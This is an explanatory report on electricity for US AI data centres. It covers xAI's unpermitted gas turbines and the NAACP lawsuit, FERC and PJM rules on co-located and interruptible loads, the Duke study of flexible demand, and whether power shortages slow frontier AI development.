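The Memphis turbines ran for more than a year before xAI received a permit, according to E&E News' *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*. xAI applied for 15 turbines in January 2025, but aerial photographs in April showed 35. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* says that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the civil rights group NAACP, which SELC represents, threatened to sue. In December 2025 a local board dismissed the appeals over the permit as moot.

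xAI has since connected Colossus 1 to the grid and kept turbines there as backup, according to Holbrook and colleagues. For Colossus 2, an xAI subsidiary bought a former power-plant site in Southaven in July 2025. The data centre is in Tennessee, but its generators are just across the border under Mississippi's rules. Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year.

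The number of turbines there rose from 18 in summer 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). xAI plans to run them until it finishes the permanent plant in early 2027.

In April 2026, the NAACP sued xAI over 27 turbines with at least 495 MW of capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The NAACP alleges that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. Actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run. A plant of that size would emit about 480 tons a year at the controlled rate that Holbrook and colleagues use as an example, 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation that puts the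 total above 5,000 tons. The figure may be higher because xAI has added turbines.

The Justice Department intervened for xAI in June. DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security. In October, xAI urged an appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military uses its Grok model for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). But on October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that Mississippi's advice did not bind the court.

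The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day. At the Nebius price, 300 MW of computing would rent for about $9.5 million a day, so the fines alone might not have deterred xAI. An order to shut down the turbines would cost the company much more than the fines.

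### Stargate in Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's first Stargate data centre, built by Crusoe in Abilene, uses on-site power to supplement the grid. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues listed it among the large AI sites running on grid power. The next month, Crusoe finished ten gas turbines there, totalling 360 MW, so that OpenAI could start large training runs before the full grid connection was ready. The site had about 300 MW in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

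Crusoe has ordered enough turbines for about 1 GW of on-site generation, though some may go to other sites. Once the grid can supply all of Abilene, the turbines can serve as backup in place of the usual diesel generators. Combining turbines with grid power carries less risk than xAI's approach in Southaven, because a court order or gas shortage that stopped the turbines would not necessarily stop the whole site. However, it requires some grid power early, which many sites can't get.

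### How much is planned and how much is running

About 3 GW of on-site generation is probably running at American data centres in late 2026. Thomas counted 2 GW in the middle of the year and expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end. Even at full power, 3 GW would supply about 7% of the 41 GW that Goldman Sachs expects data centres to draw in 2026.

Holbrook and colleagues also give 3 GW, but they count only computing equipment. A site needs much more generating capacity than that because it also has to power cooling and keep spare generators. One Texas campus, for example, will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing. At that ratio, 3 GW of computing would need almost 5 GW of generators, so the two counts are further apart than they seem.

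Plans are far larger and less certain. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 56 GW in its February 2026 edition, and Thomas's mid-year edition has about 90 GW:

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Generators under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Thomas also gives 7.8 GW as under construction, but that includes sites where work has begun only on the data centre. Other researchers count different things. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 114 GW of planned gas generation worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the US. S&P Global found 130 North American projects whose data centres have a combined capacity of 186 GW, though they may take only part of their power from on-site plants.

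A permit is weak evidence that a developer will build. One Texas developer paid $900 and received approval for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks. Another has applied for a permit to install 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW.

Equipment orders are better evidence. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power, though Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that some turbine buyers have no site and hope to resell the turbines. Thomas forecasts 5 GW at the end of 2027 if many projects are late, and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant is on time. The lower half of that range is more likely because few generators were under construction in mid-2026.

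### Factories, pipelines and air permits

On-site developers compete with utilities for turbines, and orders for the largest models already extend into the 2030s. Holbrook and colleagues report that a buyer took over someone else's delivery slot for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more after other costs. Utilities buy fewer piston engines, so these engines can add capacity that the grid would not otherwise have had. INNIO, a large engine maker, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

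Most on-site plants also need a pipeline and an air permit. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of one pollutant a year generally faces a full federal review. A gas plant emitting at the controlled rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour reaches that limit at about 259 MW. Limits are lower where the air is already poor. Around Dallas and Houston, the limit is 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

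Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter in New Mexico ran into both problems. The developer split the gas plant into two parts and proposed keeping each part's emissions just below 250 tons, with one at 248.9. The state doubted it could enforce such a narrow margin. After about 7,000 public comments, the developer switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings in August 2026. The pipeline missed its August deadline without an approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues expect no gas before April 2027.

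### When on-site power helps the region

On-site generation relieves a power shortage if the plant is new and the data centre does not rely on the grid when the plant fails. The table adds a 1 GW data centre to the invented region used earlier, which has 115 GW of capacity and peak demand of 100 GW.

| Source of the data centre's power | Capacity left for the region | Peak on the grid | Reserve margin |
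|---|---|---|---|
| The grid | 115 GW | 101 GW | 13.9% |
| An existing 1 GW plant | 114 GW | 100 GW | 14.0% |
| A new 1 GW plant | 115 GW | 100 GW | 15.0% |

A data centre that takes over an existing power plant hurts other customers almost as much as one that connects to the grid in the ordinary way. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2.9 GW of such deals in Texas, including 1.2 GW for Amazon beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Under the two deals that Texas had approved by May 2026, the data centre must cut its demand or use backup power in an emergency, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. These conditions protect the reserve margin, but other customers still lose cheap energy the rest of the time.

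New gas plants could still leave less fuel for the grid's own plants in a storm like Fern, unless the new plants ran on stored fuel or gas from new pipelines.

Many developers want to join the grid later because grid power is cheaper and more reliable. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso will serve only its data centre for five years and may then connect to the local utility's lines. If a data centre's generators keep running at peak times after it joins the grid, the region gains spare capacity or at least loses none. If they become backup that runs only when the grid fails, the grid must supply the data centre's full demand, and the region has only gained a few more years to prepare.

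### FERC's order on data centres beside power plants

FERC (2025) ruled in December that PJM's rules for data centres connected directly to power plants were unclear and unfair, and ordered new ones. One problem was that a customer could subtract unlimited on-site generation from the demand used to calculate its transmission charges. If that generation failed, the customer could suddenly draw power that PJM had not planned to supply.

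The new limit is 50 MW at each location, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Customers with contracts in place by December 18, 2025 can keep the old treatment. Others can choose among three new services:

- Firm service up to a fixed limit, for which PJM also buys capacity.
- Non-firm service, which PJM can cut when the grid is short.
- Temporary non-firm service until the lines are ready for a full connection.

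Suppose a 1,000 MW data centre has a 900 MW plant beside it and buys 100 MW of firm service. PJM needs to buy capacity for only 100 MW, but the data centre must have equipment that limits its draw from the grid to 100 MW if the plant fails. It could also reserve 900 MW of non-firm service and draw on that when the grid has spare power. PJM would end the data centre's access to the new services if it failed twice to obey an order to cut back.

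The rules encourage developers to build new generation, because developers can connect without asking PJM to reserve capacity for the whole site. But the rules do not solve the problem with existing plants. If the 900 MW plant used to sell its capacity to PJM, the region's supply falls along with the demand PJM has to cover, and PJM was already 6.8 GW short in July.

PJM proposed starting the new services in June 2029, partly because it must change its capacity market and software. In June 2026, FERC urged an earlier start and opened similar cases covering all six regional grid operators under its authority. Until the services begin, a developer in PJM can avoid the uncertainty by staying off the grid, but it must then pay for all its own spare units.

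## Data centres that accept interruptions

A data centre can also connect before the grid has enough capacity for it, without building a power plant, if it agrees to use less power when supply is tight. Grids run short for very few hours. NERC's simulation of PJM in 2029 shows a shortage in only ten of the year's 8,760 hours, even though it puts the region at high risk. In most other hours, plants built to meet peak demand are partly idle, and a new customer could use their spare capacity.

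Accepting interruptions can also shorten the wait for lines and substations. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, that the slowest and most expensive upgrades are usually those needed to deliver power in the most stressed hours. A utility that assumes a data centre will draw full power in those hours may have to order new transformers, which in 2024 took two to five years to arrive.

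### How the Duke study found room for 76 GW

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. They treated each area's highest summer and winter peaks as ceilings that its planners were already prepared to meet. They then added a constant new load to every hour and cut it whenever the total would have passed the ceiling. Suppose a region has a ceiling of 100 GW and adds 5 GW of data centres:

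| Existing demand | Room under the ceiling | Power for the data centres | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 GW | 10 GW | 5 GW | None |
| 97 GW | 3 GW | 3 GW | 40% |
| 100 GW | None | None | 100% |

The 22 areas could take more new load if that load were cut more often. With cuts averaging 0.25% of the energy the new load would otherwise use, they could take 76 GW, or about 10% of national peak demand. They could take 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. Even the lowest figure is more than the 50 GW of data-centre growth that the Energy Department expected by 2030.

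A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours a year at full power:

0.0025 × 8,760 hours = 21.9 hours

The cuts are usually partial, so they are spread over more hours, about 85 a year on average. The average cut is therefore 26% of the data centre's demand (21.9/85). The data centre keeps at least three-quarters of its power in about 60% of those hours and at least half in nearly 90%. Interruptions last 1.7 hours on average, which implies about 50 a year.

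The room varies widely between regions:

| Area | Cut 0.25% | Cut 0.5% | Cut 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 13.3 GW | 17.8 GW | 23.6 GW |
| Midwest (MISO) | 11.6 GW | 14.8 GW | 18.5 GW |
| Central plains (SPP) | 7.7 GW | 9.7 GW | 12.0 GW |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 6.5 GW | 10.0 GW | 14.7 GW |
| Southern Company (Georgia and neighbouring states) | 6.4 GW | 7.7 GW | 9.3 GW |
| Bonneville, Pacific Northwest | 1.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 2.3 GW |

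A region with a few sharp peaks has more room than one whose demand is often close to its maximum. That probably explains why the central plains have more room than Texas at 0.25%, although Texas has the larger grid.

The cuts grow much faster than the load. Going from 13.3 to 23.6 GW in PJM raises the load by 77%, but it quadruples the share of energy that each data centre gives up and raises the total energy cut sevenfold. Data centres that connect early will therefore face more interruptions as others join, unless their contracts set a limit. PJM expects about 30 GW of data-centre growth between 2024 and 2030, more than would fit in the study even with cuts of 1%.

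### What the estimate leaves out

The study does not model transmission lines, which may be unable to deliver some of the 76 GW to where it would be used. It also leaves out the time power plants need to start up and change output. But it does not count the reserves that planners hold above past peaks, which makes the estimate more cautious. Norris and colleagues say that the country will still need new peaking plants and lines, but that flexible demand can reduce how many.

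A more serious problem is that the method is based on high demand, but shortages also happen when plants fail or fuel runs short. On January 24, 2026, PJM ran short of reserves even though demand peaked about 10 GW below its winter record. With that record as the threshold, the method would have let about 10 GW of new data centres run all day without a cut.

The averages also don't show how the interruptions cluster. A mild year may have hardly any, but a five-day cold spell with peaks every morning and evening could bring ten in a week, and a developer has to design the site to handle that.

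Other new customers will compete for the same room. Suppose 13.3 GW of data centres arrive in PJM, no new plants open, and 6.8 GW of the data centres insist on uninterrupted power. The remaining 6.5 GW must then absorb all the cuts:

0.25% × 13.3 / 6.5 = 0.51%

In the worst hours, even stopping all 6.5 GW would not be enough.

Interruptions help least in the Pacific Northwest, where water can limit hydropower more than turbine capacity does. A data centre that gives up 0.25% of its energy reduces the water needed to generate its power by only 0.25%. Georgia could benefit more. Its Public Service Commission approved nearly 10 GW of new capacity in December 2025, while by the Duke method Southern Company's whole territory has room for 6.4 GW of new demand without any new plants.

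Later work has begun to account for transmission limits. In 2025, the software companies Camus Energy and encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab modelled six possible sites for 500 MW data centres in PJM. They found that the grid could supply each site in more than 99% of hours, and that flexible connections could let the data centres open three to five years sooner. Developers would also have to provide capacity for the remaining hours. Camus has a commercial interest because it sells software for managing such connections. The findings support the Duke study's main idea but not its national total, because modelling six sites doesn't establish how much the whole network could carry.

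Christopher Knittel and colleagues at MIT, also in 2025, modelled data centres in the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the West that move their work to other hours. Shifting the work lowered costs in all three regions, but it could raise emissions where renewable power is scarce, because the shifted demand makes older plants run more.

### Which AI work can wait

Training is the easiest large job to interrupt, because a run can resume from its last saved checkpoint. Companies can also delay fine-tuning, experiments and the processing of large batches of documents that nobody needs immediately. Operators can't pause a chatbot or coding agent, because it has to answer within seconds, but they can send its requests to a data centre in another region.

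Moving work to another region requires spare chips there, and companies rarely leave expensive chips idle. That region must also have spare power. Winter Storm Fern covered the eastern two-thirds of the country, so a company with sites in Virginia, Ohio and Georgia might have had nowhere nearby to send its work. Training is harder to move than individual requests, because a large run needs thousands of closely connected chips at the new site.

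Software can't bring a site's demand down to zero either. Paused servers still draw some power, and the cooling and network equipment keeps running.

### The Phoenix trial and its successors

In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI, working with EPRI and the local utility Salt River Project, tested its software on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The partners sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Some jobs could not slow down at all, while others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their speed for several hours. When the utility's demand peaked, the software slowed or paused only the flexible jobs.

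The cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours, and the jobs stayed within their agreed limits. The cut was longer than the average interruption in the Duke study and about as deep. In that study, a 25% cut would be enough in roughly 60% of the hours when a cut is needed. In the remaining hours, a data centre would need to pause more work or use another source of power.

The trial's 256 chips and their servers draw only about 0.3 MW, so the cut was under 0.1 MW. The result also depends on the mix of jobs, since a data centre that mostly answers users in real time would have less work to slow down. In December 2025 Emerald AI, the computing company Nebius and the British grid company National Grid ran more than 200 simulated grid events on 96 newer chips in London and cut power use by up to 40%.

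A better test would cover a whole data centre during a real shortage. In October 2025, Emerald AI, Nvidia and their partners announced a 96 MW site in Manassas, Virginia, for this purpose. Google has already moved from trials to contracts. In August 2025, it agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when the utilities' grids are under stress.

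### Backup generators and batteries

A data centre with its own generators or batteries can stop drawing from the grid while its computers keep running. Diesel for 22 hours at full power costs around $6,000 per megawatt, assuming about 70 gallons per MWh and $4 a gallon. Air permits limit how long the generators may run, and their tanks usually hold only a day or two of fuel.

Batteries suit short, partial cuts in grid power. A 100 MW data centre that must halve its draw for two hours needs 100 MWh of batteries, which cost about $20 million at $200 per kilowatt-hour. It would need 1,400 MWh, costing $280 million, to run without the grid through a 14-hour winter night. Slowing some of its computing first would let it buy fewer batteries.

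The sudden switch to backup power in northern Virginia in July 2026 was the largest in PJM's history and affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). In November PJM asked FERC to approve rules requiring data centres to stay connected during routine transmission faults like the one that triggered the July switch. Data centres would still use their generators when an operator asked them to.

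### What interruptions cost an AI company

At the rental price in Microsoft's contract with Nebius, losing 0.25% of a year's computing costs:

$11.6 million × 0.0025 = $29,000 per megawatt

Capacity for the same megawatt costs about $112,000 a year at PJM's current price, so a company that could avoid this charge by accepting the cuts would save money even if it opened no earlier. Opening a year sooner is worth far more, at $11.6 million per megawatt before costs.

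If an AI company earns $100 billion a year per gigawatt from its models, as Holbrook and colleagues estimate, the same interruptions would cost it $250,000 per megawatt. It would instead prefer to pay for capacity if it could get a full connection on the same date, but would still accept interruptions to open sooner. Flexibility is therefore commercially valuable mainly because it lets a data centre open earlier, and a utility that offers only a discount will probably attract fewer data centres.

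### PJM's "connect and manage" plan

PJM tried to make accepting interruptions a condition of connecting. It filed the plan, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, with FERC on August 13, 2026. The plan covered customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that began taking power after June 1, 2027, including smaller sites that later grew past the threshold. It did not apply in areas where utilities arrange their own capacity outside PJM's auction.

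PJM (2026) could have called for cuts only when supply might be too low to maintain reserves, or when a transmission overload threatened to spread. The cuts would also have applied only in years when new large loads without new capacity left the region short of its target. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. PJM warns utilities that reserves are getting low.
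2. If supply tightens further, PJM tells the utilities in each affected area how many megawatts to cut.
3. The utilities, under state rules, decide which new data centres must reduce their demand or switch to backup generators.
4. If that is not enough, PJM calls on customers it pays to use less, and then takes its other emergency steps.
5. PJM orders rotating blackouts only as a last resort.

A data centre could avoid the cuts by bringing new accredited capacity at least equal to its peak demand. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* notes that it could do this by contracting for new generation or storage. At PJM's ratings for 2029/30, a 500 MW data centre would need one of the following:

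Combined-cycle gas: 500 / 0.75 = 667 MW

Four-hour batteries: 500 / 0.57 = 877 MW

If a 500 MW data centre brought only 300 MW of accredited capacity, the other 200 MW of its demand would remain subject to cuts. Capacity that PJM bought for the data centre in the backstop auction would also count towards the exemption. But the exemption would not begin until the new capacity had sold in a regular PJM auction, so a signed contract would not be enough.

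In October 2026 Google agreed to buy the output of 890 MW of upgrades at Constellation's nuclear plants. Gayed (2026) reports in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investor newsletter, that the first upgrade is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. The upgrades would add about 854 MW of accredited capacity at a 96% rating. A data centre that relied on such a deal could open in 2028 but might have to accept interruptions for several years until all its capacity was ready. Google also agreed to buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants, which would not have counted as new capacity.

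PJM argued that the plan matched what the companies had already promised. In the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, they agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation to meet their demand. By July, 38 data-centre companies had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

### Why the companies objected and FERC said no

Data-centre companies had fought mandatory interruptions since August 2025, when PJM proposed an earlier version of the requirement for "non-capacity-backed load". Their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, argued that PJM was discriminating against one kind of customer and interfering in retail service, which states regulate.

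The claim of discrimination has some force. In the hour when demand peaks, 100 MW of demand from an old factory uses as much capacity as 100 MW from a new data centre. PJM would also have cut the data centre before customers it already paid to cut their demand. PJM answered that new large loads caused the shortfall and could avoid the cuts by bringing capacity. It also proposed a credit for loads that cut their demand, with states deciding how to divide the cost. The case for cutting new large loads first is stronger still for existing customers, who would otherwise share the risk of blackouts caused by new demand that brought no supply.

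FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. Howland reported that FERC agreed the rules might be discriminatory. According to Gayed, it also objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", which is a matter for the states. PJM had tried to avoid this problem by letting utilities and states choose the customers, but the rules still singled out new large loads for cuts. FERC accepted only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads, from which PJM will at least learn where they are and what backup they have.

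FERC had earlier denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, who wanted PJM to be allowed to refuse large loads it could not supply. RTO Insider reported that FERC pointed to several related cases and said it expected PJM to file a connect-and-manage plan. After the October ruling, PJM cannot turn new data centres away for lack of capacity or cut their power first in a shortage.

The ruling matters for the capacity shortfall too. To erase the 6,831 MW that PJM was missing in July, about 7.3 GW of peak demand would have to become interruptible:

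6,831 MW / 0.9401 = 7,266 MW

The Duke study suggests that PJM could fit that much flexible load with cuts averaging less than 0.25%, leaving aside transmission problems and plant failures.

### Interruptible service in the central plains

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) already has a similar service for very large customers. A utility can supply such a customer with power that SPP may interrupt, until the utility has enough plants or lines to supply it without interruption. The terms are meant to encourage the utility to get those plants or lines in place. PJM's filing cited this service as a model.

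In SPP, the utility requests interruptible service to connect its customer faster, whereas PJM would have imposed it on every new large load that lacked capacity. An SPP utility also has a clear reason to find permanent supply, because it must arrange enough plants for its own customers, while a data centre in PJM can draw on reserves that the whole region buys.

FERC has supported interruptible service in PJM where the customer requests it. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* describes the temporary service that FERC ordered for data centres beside power plants. The customer agrees that its power can be cut before an emergency begins, and pays for transmission but not for capacity. FERC accepted some of the detailed terms in June 2026 (Troutman Energy Report (2026)). PJM's best chance of reviving its plan is probably to offer other data centres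 a similar choice.

Since 2022, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has let large loads that want to connect within two years apply as flexible customers. They may receive more megawatts than they would with a fixed demand. Separately, Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT cut off new large loads in an emergency, whether or not they chose flexible service.

In November PJM asked FERC to let it study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible demand and on customers that bring their own capacity (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). A joint study could show which data centres the grid could serve if they accepted interruptions, but it would not give PJM the authority to cut their power. FERC's October ruling left decisions about such cuts largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes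 PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026), so a developer in PJM that is willing to accept interruptions in exchange for an earlier connection may need to negotiate with its local utility and state commission.

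## Whether scarce power slows American AI

A power shortage slows American AI only if it leaves companies with less computing and this shortfall delays better models. Neither is certain, because a company that can't get power in Virginia may find it in Louisiana, and researchers may learn to train an equally good model with fewer chips.

### Power for one training run

In 2025 the largest training runs drew more than 100 MW, and the figure had been growing 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch, forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. The forecast combines three trends:

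growth in power = growth in computing / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in length of run)

The computing in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, and leading chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year. Epoch expects runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because many already last more than 100 days and companies want results sooner. Middle values give:

4.5 / (1.40 × 1.15) = 2.8 times as much power each year

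Epoch's range is growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Even at 2.2, the power needed for a run would grow from 100 MW in 2025 to about 5 GW in 2030. Epoch did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and it is least sure about the upper end of the forecast.

So far the largest sites have kept up with the trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at one AI data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Together, these rates imply that efficiency improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% in the forecast.

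PJM went from meeting its reserve target to missing it during the same period. Scarce power therefore did not push the largest sites below their historical trend, though they might have grown faster if power had been plentiful. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

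The largest run is only part of the demand, since AI companies split their power about equally between training, experiments and answering users in 2025. American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if growth continues, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), also from Epoch. That would be close to the unfavourable case in the national balance, which used up 63 GW of spare capacity.

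### The case that power is the limit, and Epoch's reply

Access to electricity is the constraint on American computing, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an early-2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Developers choose sites mainly by how soon they can get power, and much less by its price. CSIS added that the largest technology companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

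CSIS traces the shortage to the mix of power plants. Rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but when CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, dependable capacity had not grown, because wind and solar farms had replaced coal plants. CSIS concluded that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. Utilities also have to replace retiring plants before they can offer new supply to data centres. PJM's ratings give more weight to winter, so they understate dependable capacity in summer, but the need to replace retiring plants applies in any season.

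Banks have issued similar warnings. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* describes a mismatch between AI demand and the power system that could strain the grid or slow AI progress. Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centres would be short 44 GW of power between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star. That figure compares planned demand with expected supply, so it includes projects that would have run late for other reasons.

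Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said it was more accurate to call the company short of power than short of chips, according to Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China. He complained of a lack of "warm shells", buildings with power connected and ready for chips, so the shortage is of finished buildings as well as electricity. AI companies also have a reason to stress the problem, because they want faster permits and grid connections.

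*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho and colleagues, argues instead that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It gives several reasons to expect supply to follow demand. American generation stagnated for decades because demand did, and electricity prices stayed roughly flat after inflation, so the country was not struggling to build. Energy costs little compared with chips. Companies can install gas turbines quickly, as xAI did when it opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. Data centres could also cut their power use at peak times, or companies could link several smaller sites.

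The price evidence stops in 2024, before PJM's capacity price rose ninefold. The xAI example is hard to repeat at a larger scale because a site of several gigawatts needs a major pipeline and many more turbines. Turbine manufacturers are now taking reservations for 2031. Ostrovsky acknowledges that data centres would already be cutting their power use at peak times if it were easy.

CSIS and Epoch disagree partly because CSIS looks at how long a developer must wait for power at a particular site, while Epoch looks at whether the whole country can get enough power over several years. The US could add enough capacity by 2030 even if many data centres open a year late.

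### What a high price can buy

Epoch's case is strongest on cost. At PJM's capped price, a data centre that draws 1,000 MW at the peak pays only about $112 million a year for capacity.

The debt raised for a buildout by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a figure to compare it with. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). They lent another $15.2 billion for buildings that can hold 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Per gigawatt, that comes to roughly:

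$34.5 billion + $15.2 billion / 1.43 = $45 billion

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the cost at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Over the five-year lease, the chips alone cost about $6.9 billion a year, about 60 times the capacity charge. If PJM's capacity price rose tenfold, the charge would be about a sixth of the annual cost of the chips. Energy would cost another $440 million a year at $50 per MWh.

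AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other customer for power, but a higher bid does not create a power plant or a power line. Without its price cap, PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more in July. A developer can pay extra to take another project's place in the queue for turbines, but that project then has to wait. In Oregon, negotiations over land for one Amazon campus took 21 months, and full service to the campus also depends on a neighbouring utility's substation.

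Money helps more where a company can buy a substitute for new grid capacity, such as on-site generators, batteries or another customer's agreement to use less power. Each substitute has its own lead time. Grid connection requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI.

Developers care so much about dates because a delay can cost them far more than the power itself. At the rental price in Microsoft's contract with Nebius, a 1,000 MW site that opens a year late for lack of power loses $11.6 billion of revenue, or about 100 times its annual capacity charge.

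### Empty buildings and late projects

Nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy* by NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University. In February, Sightline Climate put the share at a third. NYU DRI blames electrical equipment, especially transformers, for which the wait is now four or five years, up from 24–30 months.

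More power plants would not shorten that wait. An article in the magazine Works in Progress on why American data centres can't plug in calls the argument over gas, nuclear and solar power a distraction. PJM has the largest capacity shortfall of any grid operator that runs a capacity auction, but it can't turn a data centre away for lack of capacity. Most delays so far have come from connections, equipment and construction, while the shortage of generation mainly raises prices and the risk of blackouts.

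Some finished data centres in Silicon Valley have stood empty while waiting for power, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in an essay by Gatson. But CSIS found that California attracts little of the new construction, so these buildings are weak evidence about whether scarce power slows the leading AI companies.

No company appears to publish how many of its chips are idle for lack of power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. This is indirect evidence against large numbers of chips sitting unused, because companies would probably order fewer if that were happening. However, they place orders well in advance and can't adjust them quickly.

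Developers have also moved to places where they can get power sooner. CSIS noted that Louisiana and Mississippi, which had no data-centre capacity in early 2025, had attracted projects of several gigawatts. Training can move because it does not have to be near users. Northern Virginia keeps growing despite long waits for power because other data centres need its fast internet links. When a developer abandons a site in Virginia and builds in Louisiana instead, the country still gets the project, delayed only by the time it took to switch.

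Scarce power seems to slow frontier AI companies less than the average developer. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and permits. OpenAI's Stargate project is a harder test of that pace, because its sites are due to exceed 9 GW by 2029 but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026, with six more sites under construction.

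Goldman expects data-centre demand to grow from 41 GW in 2026 to 66 GW in 2027. If half of that growth is late, demand reaches only 53.5 GW, 19% less than planned. By a rough calculation, this would put the industry about five months behind at the planned growth rate. The leading AI companies would probably lose less time, because they can outbid others for the data centres that do open.

### Chips, memory, money and opposition

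Extra power doesn't add computing capacity if a company can't get the chips to use it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, plans to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, and its customers are asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The fast memory that AI chips need could also be a limit, because only a few companies make it.

Even so, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI reported in November 2026. If chips became 40% more efficient over that time, companies found about 1.9 times as much power to run them (2.6/1.4), though much of it was outside the US. Demand for AI output appears to be growing faster than the supply of computing, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so companies would have used more computing if they could have got it.

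Money could become the tighter limit. The largest cloud companies are on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At $45 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 22 GW worldwide:

$1,000 billion / $45 billion = 22 GW

Goldman's forecast assumes that companies will complete about 36 GW of data-centre capacity in the US alone in 2027. Demand would grow by only 25 GW, because Goldman expects data centres to use about 70% of their capacity. Other companies are spending too, and not every data centre will hold expensive AI chips, but the gap is large enough that a shortage of chips or money could delay the construction Goldman forecasts even if every site had power.

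Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced its buildout, yet investors lent nearly $50 billion. The chip maker Broadcom guaranteed much of the debt for the chips. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed part and wanted 8.5% on the rest, which also ranks behind it for repayment. The scarcity of sites with a large power connection did not stop the project, but it led Anthropic to spread the buildings over five sites and several developers.

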